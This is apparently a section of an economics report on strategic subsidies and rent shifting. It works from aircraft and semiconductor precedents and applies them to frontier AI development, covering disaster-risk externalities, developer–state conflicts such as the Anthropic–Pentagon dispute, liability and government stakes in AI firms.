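A state may gain little by subsidizing research. Suppose that, in the quantity example, cutting unit cost by k costs a firm 1.5k². Without subsidies, each country earns 15.52. A state that subsidizes alone covers just under a tenth of its firm's research costs and earns 15.63, while the other country's payoff drops to 14.46. If both states subsidize, each covers one ninth and earns 14.40. If they acted together, they would tax research heavily enough to double its cost, and each would earn 17.28. The state that subsidizes alone gains much less than it did with the output subsidy because the firms were already using research against each other, though it would gain more if research cost less.

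Spencer and Brander also found that a state able to subsidize exports directly should tax research. The export subsidy replaces research as the way to make the rival retreat, and the tax brings research back to the level that minimizes cost. They predicted that looser international rules on export subsidies would lead governments to use more of them and cut research subsidies. At the time, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade restricted export subsidies much more than research support.

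Economists regard the case for research subsidies as more robust mainly because it does not depend on how firms compete. Spencer and Brander remarked in 1983 that price competition would not change the nature of their results as long as the products differed slightly. Brander reports that Staiger and Bagwell, who later studied research with uncertain results, found that if research lowers a firm's average cost without changing how much that cost varies, more research by one firm discourages research by the other under both price and quantity competition. A government therefore does not need to know which kind of competition its firms face.

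The government still has to know how many home firms there are and where their knowledge spreads. With many home firms, a tax can again be better than a subsidy, though knowledge that spreads among them favors a subsidy. Knowledge that spreads abroad weakens the case for a subsidy, which depends on home research making the foreign firm worse off. Spencer and Brander denied that their analysis was a recommendation. But they thought a government could commit more easily to research subsidies, since the research phase is fairly short and the payments would not have to continue for long.

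### When the value of a product grows with its use

The models so far leave out network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, the 2026 trade model in which firms choose output and research, adds them. All buyers live in the home country. The home government counts their gains, its firm's profit and the revenue from the import tax. The foreign government counts only its own firm's profit, minus the subsidy it pays.

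Network effects are a separate reason to subsidize. Buyers ignore the value that their use of a product adds for others, so they buy too little. If the two firms' products are unrelated, the best home subsidy covers a share 1/(1 + 2(1 − b)) of research costs, where b measures the strength of the network effect. The share is one third when b is zero, because a firm with market power undersupplies its customers even without network effects, and it rises to one half when b is 0.5.

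When the products are related, both governments subsidize, and a larger subsidy in one country increases the best subsidy in the other, but in the export model a foreign subsidy reduced the best home subsidy. The paper relates its result to the successive subsidies for semiconductors and electric vehicles in the United States, the European Union and China. But the response can be slight. With the paper's baseline values for research that cuts costs, moderately similar products and no network effect, increasing the home subsidy from a third to a half of research costs raises the best foreign subsidy from about 2.2 to 2.6 percent.

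Both countries can be better off than they would be without intervention, but only if network effects are strong and the products are complements (used together) or weak substitutes. When the products are moderately close substitutes, the foreign country loses at every strength of network effect that the paper examines. Both countries can gain from products that compete at all only if the home state subsidizes imports instead of taxing them. Mutual gains are more common when research improves the product than when it cuts costs, because better quality attracts users directly. With cost-cutting research, there are plausible costs at which the two countries never both gain.

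These comparisons rest on numerical examples that the paper does not fit to any real industry, but they suggest a useful distinction between substitutes and complements in AI. Two general-purpose assistants that do the same work are close substitutes, so competing subsidies for them would mostly move income between countries. Chips and AI models are complements, so a country with strong AI developers could gain from subsidizing a foreign chip maker. The paper cites the US CHIPS Act's incentives for foreign manufacturers as an example of support for a complement.

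### How well the premises fit frontier AI

The assumption that there are few firms fits AI fairly well, because training a frontier model costs too much for most companies, but that alone doesn't justify a subsidy for developers in the United States. The country has at least five, and if they were equally efficient and sold the same product, the best policy under the formula for several firms would be a tax whenever they faced fewer than four equally strong foreign rivals. A country with one serious developer and many foreign competitors would have a much better case for a subsidy.

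Above-normal profits are less certain. Developers spend heavily now in the hope of large profits later, but if imitators can match a new model quickly, the gains may go to users instead. A subsidy would then resemble the one in the entry example, with taxpayers paying for duplicated fixed costs.

Developers also sell to customers at home, so the third-country premise is false. Dropping it usually strengthens the case for subsidies, as Spencer and Brander noted in 1983, because home customers benefit from the extra output and lower prices. Foreign ownership weakens the case, because a government that supports a developer with large investors abroad gives part of the benefit to those investors.

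It is unclear whether AI developers compete on price or quantity. They publish prices and can change them in a day, which resembles the price model. But they have to order chips and build data centers long before they sell the output, and when compute is short, capacity limits how much they can sell, which is closer to the quantity model. A government that can't tell which model applies has a reason to prefer research subsidies, but AI research spreads quickly. If foreign developers can use much of what home developers discover, they may have little reason to cut back.

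The largest omission is the disaster loss. In the quantity example, a subsidy of 3 by one state alone raises world output from 8 to 9, which only benefits buyers. If each unit of output from either firm also adds d to the home country's expected disaster loss, the best subsidy falls to 3 − 0.75d. It reaches zero when d is 4, the profit each firm earned per unit before any government intervened. Above that, the state should tax its own firm, even though the foreign firm will gain sales.

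## What subsidies did in aircraft and semiconductors

Economists have studied rent shifting especially closely in passenger jets and memory chips. In both industries, a few firms bear large fixed costs, production gets cheaper with experience, and rival governments have paid to keep their own firms in the market.

### How a small subsidy can decide who enters

*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) reduces the argument for subsidies to a choice between producing and staying out. In its example, Boeing and Airbus can each build a 150-seat jet, which they would sell only in other countries, and the market is big enough for only one of them.

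| Profits (Boeing, Airbus) | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy, Boeing produces | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| No subsidy, Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Airbus subsidy of 10, Boeing produces | −5, 5 | 100, 0 |
| Airbus subsidy of 10, Boeing stays out | 0, 110 | 0, 0 |

Without a subsidy, there are two equilibria, one in which only Boeing produces and one in which only Airbus does. Krugman assumes that Boeing has a head start and commits first, so Airbus stays out. But if Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 before Boeing commits, Airbus will produce regardless of what Boeing does. Boeing would then lose 5 by producing, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, and Europe is 100 better off after paying the subsidy. In the earlier example, where firms chose quantities, a subsidy costing 18 gained the country only 2 because both firms stayed in the market.

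The result depends on numbers that a government can't observe. Suppose Boeing has lower costs and would earn 5 even with Airbus in the market. Boeing then produces despite the subsidy, Airbus earns 5 including its subsidy of 10, and Europe loses 5 overall. Krugman himself said that even the best-informed government won't know the payoffs or how the foreign firm will respond. He also expected retaliation. In telecommunications equipment, European governments each bought from their own suppliers, so none of those suppliers could reach the scale that the whole European market would have allowed.

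### Who gained from Airbus

Airbus, founded in 1970, was a consortium owned by the governments of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Spain. It could borrow money that it had to repay only if its planes made a profit. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) simulated the competition between its first plane, the A300, and Boeing's 767.

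In the simulation, each firm spends $1.5 billion on development and then chooses how many planes to sell each year. Each doubling of a firm's cumulative output cuts its production cost per plane by about 13 percent. Airbus sells from 1979 and Boeing from 1982, and both planes are obsolete after 1998. Baldwin and Krugman set the remaining values so that the model matched the market in 1984, when airlines bought 48 of these planes at about $50 million each, roughly 40 percent of them from Airbus. To match those figures, they had to assume that an Airbus plane cost 17 percent more to build than a Boeing plane when both firms had built the same number. They then ran the model again without Airbus.

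| Effect of Airbus's entry (billions of 1974 dollars, discounted at 5 percent) | Gain to airlines and passengers | Subsidy cost or lost profit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | −1.47 | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | −5.28 | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 |

The last column adds up to a loss of about $1.2 billion for the world as a whole. Airbus's entry lowered plane prices, but it also duplicated development costs, and many of the planes cost more to build. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that the A300 had made both Europe and its neighbors poorer.

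Boeing entered the market despite the subsidy, so the subsidy did not work as Krugman's table describes. In the simulation, competition from Airbus lowers Boeing's price but raises its sales. Boeing sells 573 planes with Airbus in the market and 542 without, since a monopolist would have kept output low and charged $63 million to $70 million a plane. Similarly, a firm that makes most of the effort in the contest model responds to a stronger rival by trying harder. The two models are closely related. Baldwin and Krugman assumed that a 1 percent cut in price raises sales by 2 percent. If sales rose by only 1 percent, total revenue would be fixed and the firms would divide it in proportion to output, just as they divide the chance of winning in the contest in proportion to effort.

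Europe's result is close to zero and could easily be a gain or a loss. Europe gains about $0.6 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent and loses $0.9 billion at 10 percent. If airlines respond less to price, with sales rising 1.57 percent for each 1 percent cut, the subsidy costs only $0.3 billion and European buyers gain close to $2 billion. By contrast, as long as airlines can postpone their purchases, the United States loses and the rest of the world gains at every value Baldwin and Krugman tried.

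Two economists published criticisms alongside the study. Richard Harris objected that it inferred the size of the subsidy from an assumed rate of return, and that it treated Boeing as unsubsidized despite its close ties to the US military. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell-Douglas might have entered if Airbus had not, in which case Boeing would never have had a monopoly for Airbus to break. She also argued that a manufacturer learns across generations of aircraft. The A300 may therefore have helped Airbus build its later planes, whose deliveries had overtaken those of its American rivals by the 2000s (Rogelberg 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). A study of one plane would miss that benefit, as well as later costs such as the German government's exchange-rate guarantee, which Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, put at some 240 million marks for 1990 alone.

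### Agreements to limit aircraft subsidies

In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to cap direct government support at a third of a new plane's development cost and to ban new production subsidies. *Airbus versus Boeing revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik 2004) estimates demand for wide-body aircraft and uses it to study prices before and after the agreement. Prices rose by about 3.7 percent, consistent with a 5 percent increase in the manufacturers' marginal costs. Other changes in the early 1990s could account for part of the price increase, but the increase fits the export model, in which buyers lose when two exporting countries agree to stop subsidizing.

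The agreement broke down in 2004, when each side filed a case against the other at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the American case, DS316, the WTO found that European governments had failed to remove subsidies that had caused Boeing to lose sales. In October 2019 it authorized countermeasures on up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported. In the European case, DS353, an arbitrator limited Europe's countermeasures to just under $4 billion a year in October 2020. The office of the US Trade Representative argued in *EU Has No Legal Basis to Impose Aircraft Tariffs* (2020) that this award concerned only a tax break that had since been repealed, and that the arbitrator had rejected Europe's claims over military and NASA research. Both sides imposed tariffs, largely on industries unrelated to aircraft. The products affected included wine, spirits,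 cheese and tobacco (Euronews, 2026).

In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years. The United States kept the right to reimpose its tariffs if European support for Airbus crossed a "red line," as Trade Representative Katherine Tai put it in a White House press call (2021). MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026) reports that the European Commission extended its suspension in July 2026, noting that Washington had not reimposed its tariffs. Reuters described the extended truce as indefinite.

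It was soon under strain. On June 29, 2026, the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had announced a €3 billion ($3.4 billion) loan to Airbus for research and development, the bank's largest corporate loan ever. Boeing asked Washington to demand a full account of the terms. On October 26 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office still had no details and the loan risked violating the 2021 deal. The EU rejected the claim, as Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026) reports. Whether a loan is a subsidy depends on what a private lender would have charged, and an outsider can't judge that without seeing the contract.

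The WTO cases took 15 years to produce the first authorized tariffs. That delay is tolerable for an airframe that stays on sale for about 20 years, but several generations of AI models could be released and replaced before a similar case about AI subsidies reached a ruling.

### Memory chips and the 1986 agreement

Japan's very-large-scale integration (VLSI) project, named for the packing of many thousands of circuits onto a chip, ran from 1976 to 1980. The trade ministry brought together five competitors, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, and paid about 40 percent of the roughly 70 billion yen budget. The firms shared research on manufacturing methods but kept competing for customers. By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms sold most of the world's DRAM, the standard memory chip, and most American producers had stopped making it.

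It is hard to say how much of this Japan owed to the project, because its firms also invested heavily and had a home market that was difficult for foreigners to enter. Baldwin and Krugman examined the home market in another 1988 simulation, *Market Access and International Competition*, which covered an early generation of memory chips. They found that without a protected home market, Japanese firms would have been uncompetitive at home and abroad. The protection still left Japan worse off overall, so, as with the A300, the policy created exporters without making the country richer.

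The United States responded first with a trade agreement. In the US–Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986, Japan agreed to stop its firms from selling chips below cost in the United States and other countries. A side letter recorded an expectation that foreign firms would win 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. In 1987 Washington decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

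Japan's government pressed its firms to hold back output, and memory prices rose sharply. Much of the extra profit went to the Japanese firms, since few American producers were left to share it. American computer makers paid more for memory, and Samsung of South Korea expanded into a more profitable market. The price floor resembled the matched taxes in the price-competition model, which raise the earnings of both countries' firms at the expense of buyers. But here the United States had few firms left to benefit, and Samsung was free to expand. The foreign share of the Japanese market passed 20 percent at the end of 1992, about a year late.

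Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, find that US officials in this period repeatedly misidentified which technologies were strategic, and that their policies failed to achieve their stated goals. Ding and Dafoe argue that a technology merits the state's attention only if it is important, has effects that private firms don't take into account, and has benefits that a rival country can't freely share. They consider basic medical research less strategic because its benefits spread easily to rivals.

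### What SEMATECH did to research spending

SEMATECH was a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987. The federal government paid about $100 million a year, half of the budget. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether the consortium led its members to do more research or less. It could have led them to do more by letting them commit to research that helped the whole industry, which no firm would fund alone, or less by sparing them from paying separately for the same work.

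Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales before and after the consortium began, for members and for American chip makers that did not join. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide changes in each year. Membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, which was roughly $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the members' research budgets. The drop was larger than the government's contribution, so total research spending fell even with public money included.

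Irwin and Klenow took this as evidence that members were avoiding duplication. If so, the consortium was useful, but its members had enough reason to pay for it themselves. However, the members were mostly the industry's large firms, and if large firms would have cut research in those years anyway, the estimate overstates SEMATECH's effect. American chip makers regained the largest share of world sales in the early 1990s, but they did so with microprocessors as well as better manufacturing, while Korean firms were taking memory sales from Japan. It is therefore hard to say how much of the recovery was due to the consortium.

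### Learning that crosses borders

The case for subsidizing chips often rests on learning by doing, the fall in cost that comes with production experience. A subsidy today gives the home firm a lasting cost advantage if only the producer learns, but it also lowers the foreign firm's costs if everybody learns from that experience.

Irwin and Klenow measured how much chipmakers learn from their own and others' production in an earlier study, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using data on seven generations of memory chips. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience, a steeper decline than Baldwin and Krugman assumed for aircraft. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from one made by another firm. But the rest of the industry makes far more chips than any one firm, so firms still learned a lot from others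 in total. They learned no less from a chip made by a foreign firm than from one made by another domestic firm. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, which limits how long a subsidized lead can last.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2024) studies the more recent semiconductor industry, in which specialized factories make chips that other companies design. Its preliminary estimates show less learning by doing than most people suppose, and significant spillovers between countries. Goldberg and colleagues think that customers carry much of the knowledge, because a chip designer works closely with factories in several places. Firms also deliberately transfer technology through licences, joint research and foreign investment. A country that relies on these transfers could lose them if firms choose to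 stop or a government makes them stop.

Although spillovers of this kind weaken the rent-shifting motive, they can still make subsidies worthwhile for the world as a whole. Each country would then tend to spend too little, because part of the benefit goes abroad, and a "subsidy race" would be less wasteful than it looks. Krugman doubted that anybody could measure the effect well enough to base policy on it. He said nobody really knew whether a dollar of semiconductor research brought ten cents of benefit to others or ten dollars.

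### The CHIPS Act and China's chip funds

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip factories and gave firms a 25 percent tax credit on their investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. The largest grants included up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC of Taiwan and $4.7 billion for Samsung. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel's shares in exchange for money it had awarded but not yet paid. If the shares rise, taxpayers recover some of the profit the subsidy creates, as European governments hoped to do with Airbus.

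Support for TSMC and Samsung makes little sense as rent shifting, because most of the profit goes abroad, but it makes more sense as insurance against losing access to factories in East Asia. The right measure of success would then be how much advanced production the United States could rely on in a crisis, and at what cost, rather than profits. It is early to judge the results, because the Commerce Department completed most of the large awards only in late 2024 and a factory takes years to build and fill. Anyone trying to repeat Irwin and Klenow's comparison would also struggle to find similar firms that received no help, since the tax credit is open to all of them.

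China's central government has used a series of investment funds to buy shares in chip companies. The first raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second 204 billion in 2019 and the third 344 billion in 2024. Goldberg and colleagues found that China's support was large but not exceptional for a market of its size. By 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips for Huawei phones that were more advanced than many foreign observers had expected. It is unclear how much the funds contributed to this, because American restrictions on chip sales were pushing Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers at the same time.

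### How far the precedents apply to AI

The first reason for caution in applying the Airbus case to AI is the number of firms. Baldwin and Krugman found no part of the jet market that supported more than two close substitutes. When Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas built similar three-engine jets, both lost heavily, and Lockheed left civil aircraft. Frontier AI has many more than two developers, so a subsidy like the one in Krugman's table is unlikely to drive out all the rivals. The memory chip industry, with competitors in several countries and room for a newcomer like Samsung, is a better guide. If the cost of training drives out all but two or three developers, the aircraft case will become more relevant.

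Learning by doing also works differently in AI. An aircraft maker's unit costs fall as it builds the same plane hundreds of times. An AI developer replaces its models within months, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing. The developer mostly learns how to train the next one. Mann's point about learning across generations therefore matters more for AI than the learning curve for a single product. If AI systems come to do much of the research on their successors, a lead could reinforce itself in a way that it never could in jets or memory chips, and estimates from those industries would understate what an early subsidy can do.

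Whether a country keeps that lead depends on how knowledge spreads. Krugman suggested that knowledge stays within a country when it passes by personal contact, as in Silicon Valley, and spreads abroad when foreign firms can learn it by taking the product apart. AI involves both kinds of knowledge. Anyone can study a published method or a model with public weights, but much of the skill in running a large training project belongs to the people who have done it. The chip studies suggest that a government should expect substantial spillovers abroad, but they can't be used to predict how large these will be for AI, particularly if developers publish less and states restrict more.

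Dependence on foreign suppliers was a smaller problem for Airbus than it is for most AI developers. The A300 flew with American engines, but the United States did not withhold them. Ding and Dafoe cite aircraft engines as a technology with high barriers to entry, where Chinese defense firms still lag despite government support. They cite integrated circuits, from 1980 on, as one that an adversary could cut off. Most AI developers buy chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan with Dutch lithography machines. A subsidy to a developer can therefore end up as higher profits for its suppliers, and the developer can't use it to buy chips that another government refuses to let it have. Neither the A300 simulation nor the SEMATECH study includes a supplier of this kind.

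Neither industry posed a shared danger, which would have to be subtracted from the benefits of a subsidy. Most of Airbus's benefits came from extra planes and lower prices. In the simulation, airlines bought 971 planes with Airbus in the market and 542 without it. If the 429 extra planes had also imposed an expected loss on the rest of the world, an average of a little over $4 million per plane, in the same discounted dollars, would have cancelled the rest of the world's entire gain. With AI, the expansion that helps customers may also add to the disaster loss, so a subsidy that benefits other countries in the aircraft model could harm them.

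SEMATECH's members spent less on research, which would make a race safer in the contest model, where danger rises with effort. But they could have advanced just as fast if they saved money by avoiding duplication. If danger depends instead on how capable AI systems are, a consortium that lets developers reach the same capabilities for less money would not reduce it, and could increase it if they spent the savings on larger models.

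## Where the aims of firms and their home states part

A government that subsidizes or restrains a developer is acting through a firm with its own aims. A project may be worth more or less to the country than to the firm, so the state may want a project that the developer would turn down, or want to stop one that the developer finds profitable.

### The parts of the gap

Suppose a project costs a developer 8 and raises its chance of winning a prize of 100 by 10 percentage points, while foreign developers' combined chance falls by the same amount. The developer expects a net gain of 2. Its home state starts from the same 2 and then makes several adjustments.

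The state adds the security premium. If B is 100, ten points of probability are worth another 10. The state also adds benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as ideas that other home firms pick up, or the value a home bank gets from a better model beyond what it pays for access. Suppose these come to 3.

The state subtracts from this the harm that the rest of the country would suffer and the developer wouldn't pay for. It also subtracts the part of the gain that goes to foreign shareholders, which is a fifth in this example. Foreign customers can widen the gap too, though the example has none. A sale abroad earns the developer as much as a sale at home, but the state doesn't count the foreign buyer's benefit, and it may count a loss if the buyer works for a rival's army.

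Whether the two sides agree depends on the project's cost and the unpaid harm.

| Cost to the developer | Harm it doesn't pay for | Developer's gain | Country's gain | Who wants the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 9.6 | Both |
| 11 | 16 | −1 | −3.8 | Neither |
| 11 | 5 | −1 | 7.2 | Only the state |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | −1.4 | Only the developer |

A developer and its state can agree even when the world as a whole loses. In the first row, the foreign country loses 10 in expected prize money and another 10 if it has the same security premium. That is about twice what the home country gains, before counting any harm abroad.

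Firms and their home states often differ in how much they value the future. An investor who requires a return of 15 percent a year values a payoff of 100 in ten years at about 25, while a government that discounts at 3 percent values it at about 74. For the same reason, the investor gives less weight to distant harms. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) describes how the two companies had to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He may have expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. But governments aren't always more patient, since a president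 facing an election may look less far ahead than a founder who controls a company.

### Why a state may value an industry more than its owners do

Ding and Dafoe multiply the three qualities they look for in a strategic asset (importance, effects that firms ignore, and an advantage over rivals), so an asset that lacks any one isn't strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it doesn't need attention from the top of government. Importance alone therefore doesn't make a firm's aims differ from its state's. A vital industry can do without government help if its owners already have enough reason to invest.

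Ding and Dafoe describe three sources of externalities, the effects that firms ignore. Some industries have high barriers to entry because returns come slowly or depend on long experience, so private investors put in less than the country would like. Other assets, such as nineteenth-century American railroads, benefit so many businesses that their owners can't collect most of the value. And some goods have few substitutes and few suppliers, so an adversary could cut them off. Before the First World War, Germany relied on nitrates from Chile to make explosives, and a British blockade stopped the shipments during the war. A manufacturer choosing the cheapest foreign supplier doesn't consider what a cutoff would do to the army.

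Each source helps explain one part of the gap between the aims of firms and their home states. The danger of a cutoff explains much of the security premium, spillovers explain the benefits to home firms and users, and slow returns explain part of the difference in time horizons.

Ding and Dafoe find all three in AI but consider the spillovers most central, because AI can improve work in many industries. They cite a study of six earlier technologies of this kind, which found that large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development. This argument supports helping hospitals and manufacturers adopt AI more than it supports funding the race between developers. Private money for the race was plentiful in 2026. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September.

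The sources can also call for opposite policies. When Ding and Dafoe wrote in 2021, American companies had about half of the world market for chip-making equipment. Withholding that equipment from China would exploit its dependence on it. But the American industry keeps its lead partly by selling worldwide, and the lost sales could strengthen its European and Japanese competitors.

This scheme leaves out the disaster loss. Ding and Dafoe list ozone as important and subject to externalities, yet not strategic, because the effects don't favor one country over another. A worldwide AI catastrophe would get the same score, so a government guided only by the formula would find reasons to fund its developers but none to slow them down. Ding and Dafoe do say that assets like ozone may still deserve government attention.

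In the 1980s, the US government overestimated the strategic importance of some technologies and underestimated that of others. In 1986 it negotiated limits on imports of machine tools from Japan and other countries, treating the whole industry as strategic. Many of the tools were standard models that several countries made, and the limits held back new European suppliers who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Two years later, military planners were surprised when Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fiber essential to missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Ding and Dafoe warn that even when a government correctly identifies a strategic technology, cost overruns and wasteful lobbying could outweigh the benefits of intervening.

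### Where developers and the state agreed in 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but it leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The pact is the closest match to the table's first row, in which both sides want speed, but a company may sign because refusing would anger the president. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed it and called it only "a start."

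Both sides have also wanted caution. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies reported them to the government. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. It said they were also bringing forward the move of their own systems to newer encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

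Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, had urged everyone to upgrade faster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and companies then coordinated their statements to calm the public. Agreement was relatively easy here because the developers would bear some of the harm themselves. They depend on encryption to protect their models and their customers' data.

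### When the state wanted a pause

The firms and the government agreed less about the research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

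The joint statement announced no pause. It argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The disagreement depends largely on what an adversary could do without American help. Let q be the chance that it finds an attack on its own before defenders upgrade, and t the chance that it steals the attack if American developers find it first. American research then raises the adversary's chance of getting the attack from q to q + (1 − q)t. If t is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the chance rises from 20 to 28 percent. If q is 0.8, it rises only from 80 to 82 percent. Pausing the research therefore prevents much less harm if the adversary is likely to succeed anyway, and defenders lose some warning time in both cases.

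The developers' argument assumes that q is high. They may be right, but they have an interest in believing it, since they would lose research in a pause, while a theft would mostly harm other people. Intelligence officials may know more about Chinese capabilities, but they have not published an estimate that outsiders could check.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Publicly, the administration was urging developers to press ahead. In the contest model, secrecy has one advantage, because foreign developers can't respond to a restraint they don't know about. But it prevents voters and Congress from judging whether the restraint is reasonable.

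Chip makers are in a similar position when they want to sell to Chinese customers whom Washington would rather leave without advanced chips.

### When the state wanted fewer limits

In its dispute with the Department of Defense, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the use of its models than the government did. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

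After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. Anthropic challenged both designations, with mixed results so far. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order forbidding military contractors to do business with it.

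On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. This is a worry about depending on an American supplier, and Ding and Dafoe note that relying on a single source can be risky even when it is domestic.

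In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

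The case only partly fits the third row of the table, because the two sides disagreed about how the military could use existing models, while Anthropic went on developing new ones. Its refusal is also hard to explain by the contract alone, since the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It may not have expected so severe a response, or it may have thought that giving in would do it more harm with customers and staff. It may also have acted on principle. A model in which developers care only about V leaves out that last motive, so it would predict too little resistance to a government that wants fewer limits.

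### Liability and procurement

Liability makes a firm pay for harm it would otherwise ignore, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September 2026, runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. The developer can lose at most its whole value, so its own expected loss is at most $14 billion, or 14 percent of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance could raise that share if insurers were willing to cover such a loss.

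Liability alone can also make a firm too cautious from its state's point of view. In the first row of the table, full liability would turn the developer's gain of 2 into a loss of 3. The developer would then drop a project that the state wants, because it would pay for the harm but receive nothing for the security premium or the benefits to others. A state could correct this by combining liability with a subsidy for those benefits.

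A government can attach conditions to what it buys. It could require safety tests, which would give developers a commercial reason to pass them. In the Anthropic dispute, the government used the same power against a developer's own limits. Anthropic stood to lose more than the contract, because a company that loses its place in the military supply chain may also lose the business of military contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other developers expect similar treatment, they have a reason to drop their own limits before the government asks.

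### Government shares in AI companies

A government can also become a part-owner of an AI firm. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Washington might do so. In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). The donated shares, between 1 and 5 percent of OpenAI in one account, would start a public wealth fund that pays citizens part of the returns from AI. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion. OpenAI had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The July reports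 describe talks but no agreement, and it is unclear whether the talks have gone further since.

Such a stake would give the state money without changing what the firm does. Suppose that, in the race with two firms in each country, the state owns a share s of a firm. The other owners receive 1 − s of the prize and bear 1 − s of the cost, so they stop adding effort where

(1 − s)V × (rivals' effort) / X² = (1 − s)c.

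A state's share s in a firm scales the firm's prize and its cost by the same factor, 1 − s, so the factor cancels and the firm's effort does not change. With V = 100 and c = 1, total effort stays at 75. If each unit of effort adds 2 to each country's expected disaster loss, that loss stays at 150 per country. A home state with 5 percent of both home firms collects 0.625, which is 5 percent of their combined expected profit of 12.5. A risk levy on each unit of effort, by contrast, would raise the firm's cost without raising its prize, so the firm would reduce its effort.

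Public ownership may also make a government less willing to regulate. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict of interest. Suppose a safety rule would cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, or $280 billion. A government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $14 billion. How much this matters depends on whether the government already treated its firms' profits as national income. If it did, as states do in the contest model, the donation of shares only moves money from shareholders to the treasury and hardly affects the case for the rule.

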